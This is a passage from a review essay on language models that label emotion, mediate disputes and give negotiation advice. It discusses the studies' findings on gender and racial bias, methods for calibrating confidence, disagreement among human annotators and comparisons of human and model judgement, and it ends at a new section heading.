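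Emotion matters more in disputes than in ordinary deal-making. In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025) studied 2,025 text chats in which two participants acted out a dispute over a purchase. One played a buyer who had ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and received the wrong one. The other played a seller who insisted that the listing had never promised a Bryant jersey. They argued over a refund, their bad reviews of each other and who should apologize, and either could walk away.

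For each message, GPT-4o divided a total weight among seven labels, including anger, compassion and neutral, and the researchers averaged each label's weight over the chat. Average anger correlated at 0.54 with the frustration participants reported afterwards, compared with 0.29 for an older emotion classifier. Fear had a correlation of 0.36 and sadness 0.16.

The paper presents this as a match with the disputants' "actual emotions", but the disputants reported whether each side had *expressed* frustration, and the researchers averaged the two people's answers. The result shows that GPT-4o can tell heated disputes from calm ones, but not that it can identify which person was angry or what either of them felt. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in reported frustration unexplained.

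The labels were surprisingly informative about how satisfied people were afterwards. On average they accounted for 27% of the variation in participants' feelings about the outcome, the process, the relationship and themselves. For some of the buyers' ratings it was nearly half, even though the calculation ignored what the two sides had agreed. (This is a fit to finished conversations, and an insulting offer can cause both the anger and the dissatisfaction.)

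Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers, whether or not the dispute was resolved. In disputes that ended in a walkout, sellers had responded with anger of their own. The buyers' anger faded when sellers stayed calm.

A tool that looks for this pattern and steps in early would depend on correctly labelling the seller's first few replies. Models wrongly detect anger more often in African American English, so a calm seller who writes in it could look like the person escalating the dispute. Rakshit and colleagues warn that automated methods might label certain groups "angry" and treat them unfairly.

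They also report little evidence that gender and culture interact to shape the labels, and they take this as a sign that there is no systematic misclassification. This is weak reassurance, because an interaction would mean only that the effect of gender differs between cultures. If the model overstated the anger of men and women from one culture by the same small amount, its labels would be systematically wrong without any interaction. A proper test would compare the model's labels with trustworthy labels for each group, which the study does not do.

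### Can an AI mediator calm people down?

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, let a model intervene in the jersey dispute. The 164 participants played the seller, always against GPT-4o as the buyer. GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, people recruited online mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. A smaller model read each new message and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10, and GPT-5 wrote a message whenever the rating was above 7.

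Another model, GPT-4.1, measured emotion in the sellers' messages. After the AI mediator stepped in, average negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. The unmediated disputes are a useful comparison because people often calm down a little after a heated moment anyway.

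This finding depends on how accurate GPT-4.1's labels are. Hale and Gratch checked them by having 255 people rate 50 of the sellers' messages for the same emotions.

| Emotion | Correlation between GPT-4.1 and average human rating |
|---|---|
| Anger | 0.58 |
| Compassion | 0.44 |
| Neutral | 0.39 |
| Joy | 0.32 |
| Sadness | 0.10 |
| Fear | 0.03 |

These figures are rough because they come from only 50 messages. The true correlation for anger could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7. The correlations for sadness and fear are indistinguishable from zero, yet the study's measure of negative emotion adds all three emotions together.

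The difference between the types of mediation was not significant for any single emotion (p = 0.07 for anger, 0.07 for fear and 0.56 for sadness), so the main result depends on combining them. Fear contributed about as strongly as anger, although there is no sign that GPT-4.1's fear label corresponds to what people mean by fear.

OpenAI's models also played the buyer, acted as mediator and scored the results. When GPT-4.1 labelled each message, its input included the earlier conversation, presumably with whatever the mediator had just written. A soothing message from GPT-5 might therefore lead GPT-4.1 to label the seller's next reply as calmer than a person would. The study does not show that this happened, but human ratings of the messages just before and after each intervention could test it fairly cheaply.

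Results for outcomes that don't depend on emotion labels are less certain. Sellers or buyers walked away from 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with none and 58% with a human one. These differences were not significant (p = 0.53), but detecting a gap as large as the one between AI and human mediators would need more than 300 disputes of each type, so the result doesn't show that AI mediation fails. When the two sides cared about different things, the AI mediator seemed to help them reach deals worth more in total, but this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

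The mediators' messages suggest a simpler explanation than skill with emotions, which is that the AI proposed trade-offs more often. It did so at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators, according to a language model that coded the messages. In one case the AI proposed a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it. A human mediator only told both sides they would have to compromise. The human mediators were novices, and a professional would presumably have made concrete proposals too.

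The paper does not compare results by gender or race, and its sample is hardly large enough to do so. About 16% of the participants were Black, roughly 34 people spread over two roles and several conditions. Hale and Gratch point out that a biased model could not be a neutral mediator, but whether this one treats disputants equally is untested.

### Salary advice for women and men

When someone asks a model for advice on negotiating without saying what they want, the model has to guess, and it may have little to base the guess on except a name.

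Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested models in that situation with 86,000 requests about negotiating a job offer. In their first experiment, 6,000 open-ended requests stated the candidate's gender, and the models recommended $2,408 more for men on average. The other 80,000 requests indicated gender only through a first name and matching pronouns. Qualifications, experience and job were the same for women and men.

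All four models recommended higher salaries for men, but the size of the gap varied about tenfold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested $15,915 more for men and Llama 3.3 70B only $1,594 more, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between. The average was $5,820, but Born and colleagues rightly give it little emphasis because it depends on how the models are weighted. The models also recommended a wider negotiating range for men.

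The models then ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, from most to least important. The table gives odds ratios, where a number above 1 means the models ranked the item higher for women and below 1 means higher for men.

| Item | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
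| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. The other 24 differences aren't independent, since moving one item up a list pushes others down. But the first experiment found a similar pattern without a forced ranking. In that experiment, 80% of the models' mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of their mentions of client engagement were in advice to men.

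To see whether this pattern followed traditional roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with being a family's breadwinner or its caregiver. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the less important the models made it for men relative to women. The correlation across the 25 items was −0.71, which measures how closely the pattern follows the stereotype. A model with tiny gender differences could have the same correlation if those differences fell in the same order.

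An earlier study found similar gaps in older models and covered more groups. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what salary to request for junior and senior jobs in five fields in Denver. They added a sentence such as "I am a female" or named an ethnicity or migrant status. The models often suggested lower salaries for women, people of colour and refugees.

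Of 400 comparisons between pairs of groups, 111 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. The researchers then combined the labels with the highest suggested salaries overall into one persona and those with the lowest into another. Suggested salaries were significantly higher for the "male Asian expatriate" than for the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. This comparison is extreme by design, but it suggests that the gaps can add up when a model has several facts about a user, as a chatbot with access to old conversations might.

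The same study shows that a standard test could easily miss this bias. When the models answered exam questions in the role of different people, only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant. A chatbot could therefore show almost no bias on that test and still tell women to ask for less.

Together, the two studies make the gender gap in salary advice hard to dismiss. It appeared in models from several companies, in two sets of jobs, and both when gender was stated and when a name implied it. But Born and colleagues used only stereotypically White names, and the results of Tonneau and colleagues suggest that a test with names may not show how models treat candidates who write in African American English.

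### Could different advice be realistic?

Perhaps the models are giving women sensible advice about an unfair labour market. If employers react worse when a woman asks for a high salary, a lower request may leave her better off. As an invented example, suppose an employer offers $130,000 and will keep that offer open even if it refuses a request for more.

| Request | Chance of success for a man | His expected salary | Chance of success for a woman | Her expected salary |
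|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140,000 | 70% | $137,000 | 70% | $137,000 |
| $150,000 | 50% | $140,000 | 30% | $136,000 |

Here the man should ask for $150,000 and the woman for $140,000, so an adviser who gave them the same number would cost one of them money.

This defence needs a good estimate of how employers really behave, and the models' answers give little reason to think they are based on one. For the same candidates, Claude Sonnet 4.6's gender gap was about $16,000 and Llama's about $1,600, so they can't both be realistic. Women who follow Claude's advice would give up far too much if the true penalty for asking is near the lower figure, while Llama's advice would be reckless if it is near the higher one.

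Even a correct estimate would not justify leaving out the reason. A human coach who worried about an employer's reaction would tell the client, who might decide to take the risk or look for a better employer. A client who is given only a figure doesn't get to make that choice. She also can't see that a man with the same qualifications got a higher figure, so she has no reason to question hers.

A related defence is that women may value flexibility more than men do on average, so a model that knows only a user's gender might make a reasonable guess from it. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They also cite research in which the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when people saw the long-term cost in pay. A model could avoid guessing by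 asking users what matters to them.

The case for tailored advice is much stronger when the user asks for it. A woman who says that her last employer punished her for negotiating needs advice that takes this seriously, and someone expecting a child may well want to prioritize parental leave. In both cases the model is using what the user said about their own situation.

Advice that follows the current market could also help preserve it. If women follow a chatbot's advice to ask for less, employers will see women asking for less. A lower starting salary also affects later raises. If a woman's starting salary were lower by the full average gap of $5,820, and she and an equally qualified man both received 3% raises each year, she would have earned about $67,000 less after ten years. This is a worst case, and Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice.

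Experienced negotiators seem to want a different kind of help. In *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) worked with 32 people who negotiate access to conflict zones for humanitarian aid. The negotiators preferred tools that laid out the context, options and risks to tools that recommended a strategy. They tolerated occasional bias and invented facts because they already checked information with colleagues, which someone preparing for a job interview at home usually can't do.

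### When models do the bargaining

Some systems negotiate directly. Ma and colleagues mention that Walmart used automated software to bargain with suppliers and reached agreements with 64% of them, far above its target of 20%. If such a system is biased, it may settle the price before anyone notices, whereas a person can ignore a biased adviser.

In a 2026 paper in *Mathematics*, Khaki and Choi had copies of GPT-4 Turbo act as buyers and sellers with a stated gender and one of four racial identities. Agents that knew the other side's gender and race made more profit than those that didn't. Giving buyers an additional persona meant to improve their strategy could reduce the bias.

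These details have nothing to do with the value of the goods, so it is worrying that they were worth any money. But the advantage to the informed side does not by itself show whether the agent bargains harder with Black women than with White men, or harder with everyone when it has a description of them. To find out, one has to compare the prices each group gets from the same informed opponent.

The language used can also change how models bargain, though it mostly doesn't change what they earn. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,320 games between four older models in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one game, a model proposed how to split 100 units, and both got nothing if the other model refused. Models accepted 93% of proposals in English, 87% in Punjabi and 84% in Gujarati. Opening offers averaged 43 units in English and 38 in Punjabi. In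 a game about exchanging resources, models traded more in all three Indian languages than in English.

Average payoffs did not differ significantly between English and any other language in any of the three games. In the buying and selling game, the only reliable difference from English was that negotiations took slightly longer in Punjabi. The paper's conclusion that a model which cooperates in English "may become adversarial" in another language is stronger than these results support.

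The English and non-English games also differed in their instructions. Only the non-English prompt told models to speak and bargain solely in the given language and to "negotiate accordingly". A model could take "accordingly" to mean it should act out a stereotype of how Punjabi speakers haggle. Rewording the prompt, or writing it in the language's own script, produced much the same pattern, but the obvious control would have been to give models the same instruction for English. Sinha and colleagues stress that their results reflect patterns in training text and are not evidence about how real speakers negotiate.

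The choice of model mattered far more than the language. When selling in English, GPT-4o captured between 19 and 20 of the 20 available units of profit, while the older GPT-3.5 captured less than one. If people with less money end up with weaker negotiating agents, they could get worse deals even if the system ignores names and dialects. A test that only swaps group cues would not reveal this disparity.

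## What does a model's probability or confidence mean?

A percentage next to the label "angry" may show how strongly the model favours that label over the others on a list, what number it writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, or how often it repeats that answer. None of these is the chance that the person is angry. Estimating that chance requires comparing many of the model's labels with what people actually felt, separately for each group that the system will judge.

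### Four numbers that look alike

Suppose the marketplace tests the seller's message from the first section ("Price is in the listing. Pick up by 6 or I sell it to someone else.") in several ways. Its dashboard could truthfully show any of these figures (invented for this example) next to the word "anger".

| Figure | How the marketplace got it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | It read off the model's probability for the "anger" token | Anger's share among the labels on the list |
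| 85% | It asked the model to state its confidence | A number that the model generated as text |
| 100% | It ran the prompt ten times and got "anger" every time | How stable the answer is |
| 30% | It asked the writers of many similar flagged messages how they had felt | How often such a label is true of the writer |

Only the last figure required anyone to find out how a person felt.

The first figure is often unavailable. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models through online services, and none of the services returned usable token probabilities. If a product built on one of these services shows a percentage, that percentage is probably the model's stated confidence or the rate of agreement between runs.

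### How scores become percentages

The rescaling step described in the first section uses a function called softmax. If *z* is an option's score, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that the model's operator can usually choose. Suppose the seller's message gets scores of 2.0 for anger, 1.7 for neutral and −1.0 for joy. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 5.47 and 0.37, which add up to 13.23. The probability of anger is therefore 7.39 / 13.23, or 56%.

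| Setting | Anger | Neutral | Joy | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 56% | 41% | 3% | not listed |
| Temperature 2 | 48% | 41% | 11% | not listed |
| Temperature 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0% | not listed |
| Temperature 1, "neutral" removed | 95% | not listed | 5% | not listed |
| Temperature 1, "firm" added with a score of 2.2 | 33% | 25% | 2% | 41% |

The seller's message is the same in every row, and so are the scores for anger, neutral and joy. Yet the probability of anger ranges from 33% to 95%, and in the last row the dashboard would show "firm" instead. (In practice, editing the list also changes the prompt, which can shift the scores themselves.)

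At a fixed temperature, adding or removing other labels leaves the ratio of anger to neutral at 1.35. The percentages therefore only compare the options on the list. This is a poor fit for emotions, because a person can feel several at once. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* that if a model gives one label 60%, it has to divide the remaining 40% among the other labels, however well they fit.

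Ma and colleagues measured these probabilities for emotional and moral language in several versions of Llama 3. The larger and more heavily trained versions usually put nearly all the probability on one label. On a set of tweets, the smallest version, without further training, most often gave its top label only about 40%. A probability near 100% may therefore reflect how developers trained the model more than how clear the message is.

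The second-ranked label was not very informative either. When the models went on to name a second emotion in those tweets, it differed from that label 48% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. A result of "anger 95%, sadness 3%" doesn't rule out sadness, because the model could still name it next.

### What calibration means

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the labels it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. If *Ŷ* is the model's label, *Y* the correct label and *C* the confidence, then for every value *p*

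$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C = p) = p$$

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. With *n* answers in total and *n<sub>b</sub>* of them in bin *b*,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

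Suppose a model labels 100 messages. It gives 60 of the labels with 90% confidence, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 22 of those (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, an average gap of 11 percentage points.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a system useful. If 10% of messages are angry, a program that gives every message a 10% chance of anger is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish angry messages from the rest.

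### Calibrated overall but not for either group

Calibration is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In this invented example, a system labels 200 messages from each of two groups.

| Stated confidence | Correct in Group A | Correct in Group B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| 60% | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |

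The overall ECE is zero, but within each group it is 0.10. The system is underconfident about Group A and overconfident about Group B. If the marketplace acts automatically on every label with 90% confidence, it will be wrong about 2 people in 100 from Group A and 18 in 100 from Group B.

Overconfidence is even easier to overlook when it affects a small group. If Group B wrote only one message in 20, and the model were overconfident by 20 points when labeling those messages, the overall figure would shift by only one point.

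*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires a system to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. This protects people who belong to several groups much better, but it needs more data and computation. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes the full standard as practically infeasible with more than a few classes, which is a problem for emotion systems with 20 or 30 labels. Checking calibration separately for a few large groups is far easier if there are trustworthy labels for each group.

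### Confidence stated in words

Ibrahim and Zaki's study is the broadest recent test of stated confidence on social questions. It used 7,977 texts from 18 tasks, such as labelling emotion, politeness and persuasion. The researchers added one line to each prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100, then compared the answers with the benchmarks' labels. They used three tasks for a pilot and based their main results on the other 15.

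| Model | Median ECE over 15 tasks | ECE on emotion | Emotion labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.23 | 0.28 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.23 | 0.36 | 50% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.26 | 0.43 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.33 | 0.39 | 49% |

The best results contradict the common claim that language models can't state a trustworthy confidence in words. But every model in the table was worse calibrated on emotion than on its median task. The models also favoured a few round numbers between 70% and 95%, so ECE is sensitive to how researchers draw the bins. When each bin held the same number of answers, Sonnet 5's median ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.16, while Opus 5's rose only from 0.07 to 0.09.

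A model could be well calibrated on most tasks and poorly calibrated on another. In one task, models rated on a three-level scale how far people in online peer-support conversations explored each other's feelings. Opus 5 was right 39% of the time, barely better than guessing, and its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.51. The study also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for every permitted answer instead of writing text. Jev gave at least 90% confidence on 78% of these conversations but was right on only 38% of those. It chose the lowest level for 422 of the 498 conversations, although the benchmark had equal numbers at each level. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, so the problem isn't specific to one type of model.

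Developers can often improve calibration with little effort by using temperature scaling. They find the temperature that best matches confidence to accuracy on some correctly labelled examples, then apply it to everything else. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this surprisingly effective. Ibrahim and Zaki applied it to stated confidence, using the three pilot tasks to set the temperature, and Llama 4 Scout's median ECE on the other 15 tasks fell from 0.31 to 0.06. Opus 5 was already well calibrated, and its calibration got slightly worse.

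Temperature scaling can lower a model's confidence in a wrong "anger" label, but it doesn't change the label. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it leaves accuracy unchanged because the highest-scoring option stays the same. A single temperature also can't fix the two-group example above, where confidence needs to rise for Group A and fall for Group B.

Ibrahim and Zaki report calibration by task, not by who wrote the text. They expected Jev to be poorly calibrated on a task about Indian English, but its calibration error there (0.06) was the lowest of the 22 models in the main comparison. This is encouraging, but the task was to identify grammatical features of the dialect, not to judge the feelings of people who use it. Ibrahim and Zaki warn that one such test can't certify fairness.

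### How often an anger flag is right

The chance that a particular anger flag is right depends on both the system's error rate and the base rate, meaning how common anger is among the people the system checks.

A hypothetical system has the false positive rates for anger that Dorn and colleagues measured for SpanEmo, 60% in African American English (AAE) and 25% in other tweets. It checks 1,000 messages from each group. We assume that 10% of each group's messages are truly angry and that the system detects 80% of those. The 80% is close to SpanEmo's average detection rate across emotions, which was 82% overall and 79% in tweets with many AAE features.

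| | Other messages | Messages in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 100 | 100 |
| Angry and flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Not angry | 900 | 900 |
| Not angry but flagged | 225 | 540 |
| All flags | 305 | 620 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 80 / 305 = 26% | 80 / 620 = 13% |

Most flags are wrong in both groups because calm messages are much more common than angry ones. The dashboard would show the same word, "anger", for both groups, but the flag is almost worthless for messages in AAE. It should raise a moderator's estimate of the chance of anger only from 10% to 13%.

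The same system could look much better on a test set where half of the messages were angry. If the error rates stayed the same, a flag would be right 57% of the time for messages in AAE and 76% for other messages. If only 1% of messages were angry, those figures would be 1% and 3%. Researchers often balance their test sets so that rare labels appear often enough to study, as Ibrahim and Zaki did. A confidence score that is accurate on a balanced test can therefore be far too high in a marketplace where most people are calm.

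A deployer who doesn't know the base rate can't calculate how often its flags are right. It can still ask the writers of a random sample of flagged messages whether they were angry, though people may be reluctant to admit anger to a company that might suspend them.

### Why a repeated answer can still be wrong

Running a model several times would help if the runs made independent mistakes. If each run had a 70% chance of being right, a majority vote of five independent runs would be right 84% of the time. But the runs share the same model, prompt and message. If the model misreads the same 30% of messages in the same way every time, the vote is right only 70% of the time, and the five runs agree on every message, including the ones they get wrong.

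A low temperature can also make a model's repeated answers agree. Near zero, the model picks the top label almost every time, so a lead of 56% to 41% can become ten identical answers. When the output is a single label, repeating the prompt is mostly a slow way to estimate the token probability at that temperature. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) found that higher temperatures generally made three models' labels less repeatable but did not uniformly lower their accuracy. A deployer therefore has to measure both repeatability and accuracy.

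*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more so. Four types of error-detection method did poorly at detecting them. The paper covers incorrect answers in general, not emotion labels, but it shows the weakness of rules such as the three-of-five vote used for negotiation transcripts. As models improve, such a vote may miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

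The paper proposes using a second model, because different models often make different self-consistent errors. This should help less with social bias. All 19 models in Törnberg's study leaned towards reading texts in African American English as angry, so a second model might well make the same mistake as the first.

### When annotators disagree

Messages often have no single correct label for apparent emotion, although the examples so far have assumed that they do. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people using 28 categories. All the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of comments.

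Annotators sometimes disagree because they get tired, misread a comment or misunderstand the instructions. But disagreement isn't scattered at random, so these mistakes can't explain all of it. Disputed texts are harder to classify, for models as well as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with a human coder whose labels the researchers had set aside. In the studies with more reliable coding, average agreement was about 0.89 on texts that the other coders found clear and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Most of the models were also more sensitive to small prompt changes on texts that divided people.

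Disagreement can also reflect who the annotators are. Dorn and colleagues note that "You're a fool" may sound like an insult to White readers but often signals banter in African American communities. In their study, ingroup annotators agreed with one another about anger more than outsiders did (0.71 against 0.50, where 0 means chance-level agreement). These figures are rough because there were only three ingroup annotators. Still, pooling everyone's labels could make a message look ambiguous when people from the writer's own community find it clear.

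A model's uncertainty poorly predicts whether people would disagree. Inoshita and colleagues ran four models 40 times on each of 2,000 comments. The variation in the models' answers had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with the variation among human labels, while a much smaller model trained on the dataset reached 0.47. Three of the four models also chose "disapproval" and "annoyance" more often than people did, and "neutral" less often, an error that would hurt a curt seller.

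Stated confidence was also a poor guide to human disagreement in Ibrahim and Zaki's politeness task, where five people had rated each request. For the six models they checked, the correlation between confidence and rater disagreement was at most 0.14. The only statistically significant correlations were positive, so those models were slightly more confident when people disagreed more.

### One consensus label or the spread of judgements

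Many researchers handle this disagreement by training and testing models on a single consensus label, usually the majority vote. Others want models to predict the share of people who would choose each label, such as "70% of people would call this angry".

Consensus labels are practical because a moderator must eventually decide whether to act, a single label is easy to score, and a vote removes some careless errors. Many datasets also have only one label per text. But a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, argue that training on such labels makes models overconfident about borderline texts. In their datasets on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, an average of 75% to 83% of annotators supported the majority label. They trained a model to give a label, a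 reason and a confidence that matches how much the annotators agreed. They report that the model matched disagreement better without losing performance on the labels themselves.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that calibrating a model to majority votes can make its confidence less accurate. They generated artificial data in which one cluster of points was ambiguous, with 70% of labels for one class and 30% for another. Because the majority label there was always the same, a model calibrated to it should be nearly 100% confident, when 70% would match the labels. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) measured against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE measured against the full spread of labels from 6.3% to 9.6%, so a vendor could truthfully report an improvement by citing only the first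 result.

They calibrate against individual annotators' labels instead. One randomly chosen annotator's label per example worked as well as the full spread of labels, because over many examples the minority view appears roughly in proportion to how many annotators hold it. This answers much of the objection that predicting the spread costs too much, at least for calibration. They tested the method on images and logical inference, not emotion, so it still needs to be tested on messages like the seller's.

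Models do not very readily predict how people's labels are divided. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on emotion, hate speech and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. In 92.5% of comparisons, asking a model directly what proportion of people would choose a label came closer to the human proportions than running it ten times and counting the answers. The figure was 98.3% for highly contested texts. But counting repeated answers was usually better at predicting the majority label, so the best method depends on whether a deployer wants the proportions or the majority label.

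Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics, with ordinary chat models built on the same foundations. On contested texts, the reasoning models came closer to the actual split in human opinion in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step generally helped, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. Training that rewards a single correct answer may teach a model to settle on one even when people disagree. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

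### What a user can conclude about one person

Suppose seven out of ten annotators would call the seller's message angry. A model that accurately predicts the consensus label will output "anger", and a user can conclude that most observers like those annotators would choose that word. If the model instead accurately predicts how the labels are spread, it will output 70% for anger, which also shows the user that about three in ten would not choose it. The percentage is more useful for warning the seller, before she sends the message, that some buyers may take it badly.

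The annotators judged how she appeared to feel, so neither answer gives a 70% chance that she is angry. A model could predict their judgments with perfect calibration and still be wrong about how she felt, just as the annotators of the customer-service chats in the first section were often wrong about how the customers felt.

To estimate what writers feel, the marketplace would have to collect their own reports, calibrate the system against them, and check that calibration for each group. A score of 70% would then mean that about 70 of every 100 people whose messages get that score report being angry. The score can't show whether this seller is one of the 70. Such a score may be good enough for deciding how many support staff to schedule. But if the marketplace suspended everyone with that score, it would punish about 30 of every 100 for anger they say they did not feel.

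## Are people fairer interpreters, and do they catch a model's errors?

People are not reliably fairer than language models when they interpret others, so a biased model may be better or worse than the person it replaces, depending on the person and which groups each misjudges. Having a person check the model's output helps less than one might expect. In experiments, reviewers rejected many of a system's obvious errors but followed its moderate racial bias almost exactly, and some kept making a system's mistakes after they had stopped using it.

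### Models score higher on emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times.

| Test | What it mainly asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | What a character most likely feels | 78% | 60% |
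| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions a character feels | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | What a character should do about a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | What to think when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | How to respond to an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% and people 56%. The human scores come from earlier studies, mostly of students, and other people may do better. In the second half of the project, 467 adults took the same tests or shortened versions and averaged 62%, including 69% on a shortened STEM. The models' lead over this group is smaller.

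Some of the test questions are online, so the models may have seen them in training. But their highest score was on GECo Regulation, whose questions are under copyright, so memorization probably doesn't explain the whole lead. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024) reports an even larger gap on a test of emotional awareness, where ChatGPT-4 scored 97 and French men and women averaged 56 and 59.

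All five of Schlegel's tests have an answer key based on expert judgment or a theory of emotion. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options include joy, regret and relief. Relief fits the theory best, but Alfonso is fictional, so no one can check that answer against what he felt. A real person in his position might be worrying about who comes next, or feel guilty because his complaint got her fired.

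A high score therefore shows that a model can predict what people usually feel in a situation. This is useful, but it can make the model wrong about anyone unusual. When Li and colleagues checked labels against real writers' own reports, models also did better than strangers, but they scored far lower than on these tests.

### How biased are people?

In the classic experiment on gender and perceived emotion, Condry and Condry (1976, *Sex Differences*) had 204 men and women rate one infant's emotional responses to four arousing stimuli. Half believed the infant was a boy and half believed it was a girl. According to Herbert and colleagues, people tended to call the same reaction anger in the "boy" and fear in the "girl".

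Later researchers have not reproduced this result. In 2010, Steuer and colleagues ran a partial replication of Condry and Condry's study and found that the gender label did not affect people's ratings. In 2019, Miller found that people's explanations of why a baby was crying did not follow the stereotype either. The original finding may have been a fluke, or people may have changed since 1976, but either way it is poor evidence about how people judge emotion today.

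There is stronger evidence of human bias in decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. People also misread dialect, as the outgroup annotators did with tweets in African American English. Yet in two experiments described below, people working without AI showed no measurable racial preference. Study volunteers may be more careful than employers with a pile of applications, so a deployer can't assume its own staff are as biased as the employers or as fair as the volunteers.

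### When a biased model is still an improvement

Suppose a marketplace compares its moderators with a model, and counts how often each wrongly flags calm sellers as angry. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 20% | 22% |
| Model | 5% | 15% |

The model has a much larger gap between the groups, but calm sellers in both groups are better off with it. Rejecting it because of the gap would leave Group B with more false flags. This is the best argument for using a biased model, and it is a good one when the model reduces false flags for both groups.

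If the moderators wrongly flagged 12% of each group, the same model would still make fewer mistakes overall (10% if the groups are the same size). But Group A would get all of the benefit, and Group B would be worse off. The average error rate doesn't show whether this case or the other one applies, and neither do Schlegel's tests, because the study reports scores by test and not by the characters' social group. To find out, the marketplace would have to give its moderators and the model the same messages and check both sets of answers against what sellers in each group said they felt.

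Models are more consistent than human judges, who can differ so much that the outcome depends on who gets the case. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (2025) gives the example of Colombian asylum applicants in Miami, who were almost 17 times as likely to be allowed to stay with the most lenient judge in the building as with the strictest. Advice from an algorithm can reduce such differences. In the paper's simulations, however, highly biased advice could do more harm coming from an algorithm than from equally biased people, because the algorithm's advice never varied.

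When a seller objects to being judged angry, a human moderator can ask her what she meant and change their mind. A typical labelling system doesn't do this, and any explanation it generates may not be the real reason for the label. People also rationalise their judgements, and a moderator with thirty seconds per case has no time to ask. Human review therefore has this advantage only if the organisation gives its staff the time and authority to reverse a decision.

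### One error in many organisations

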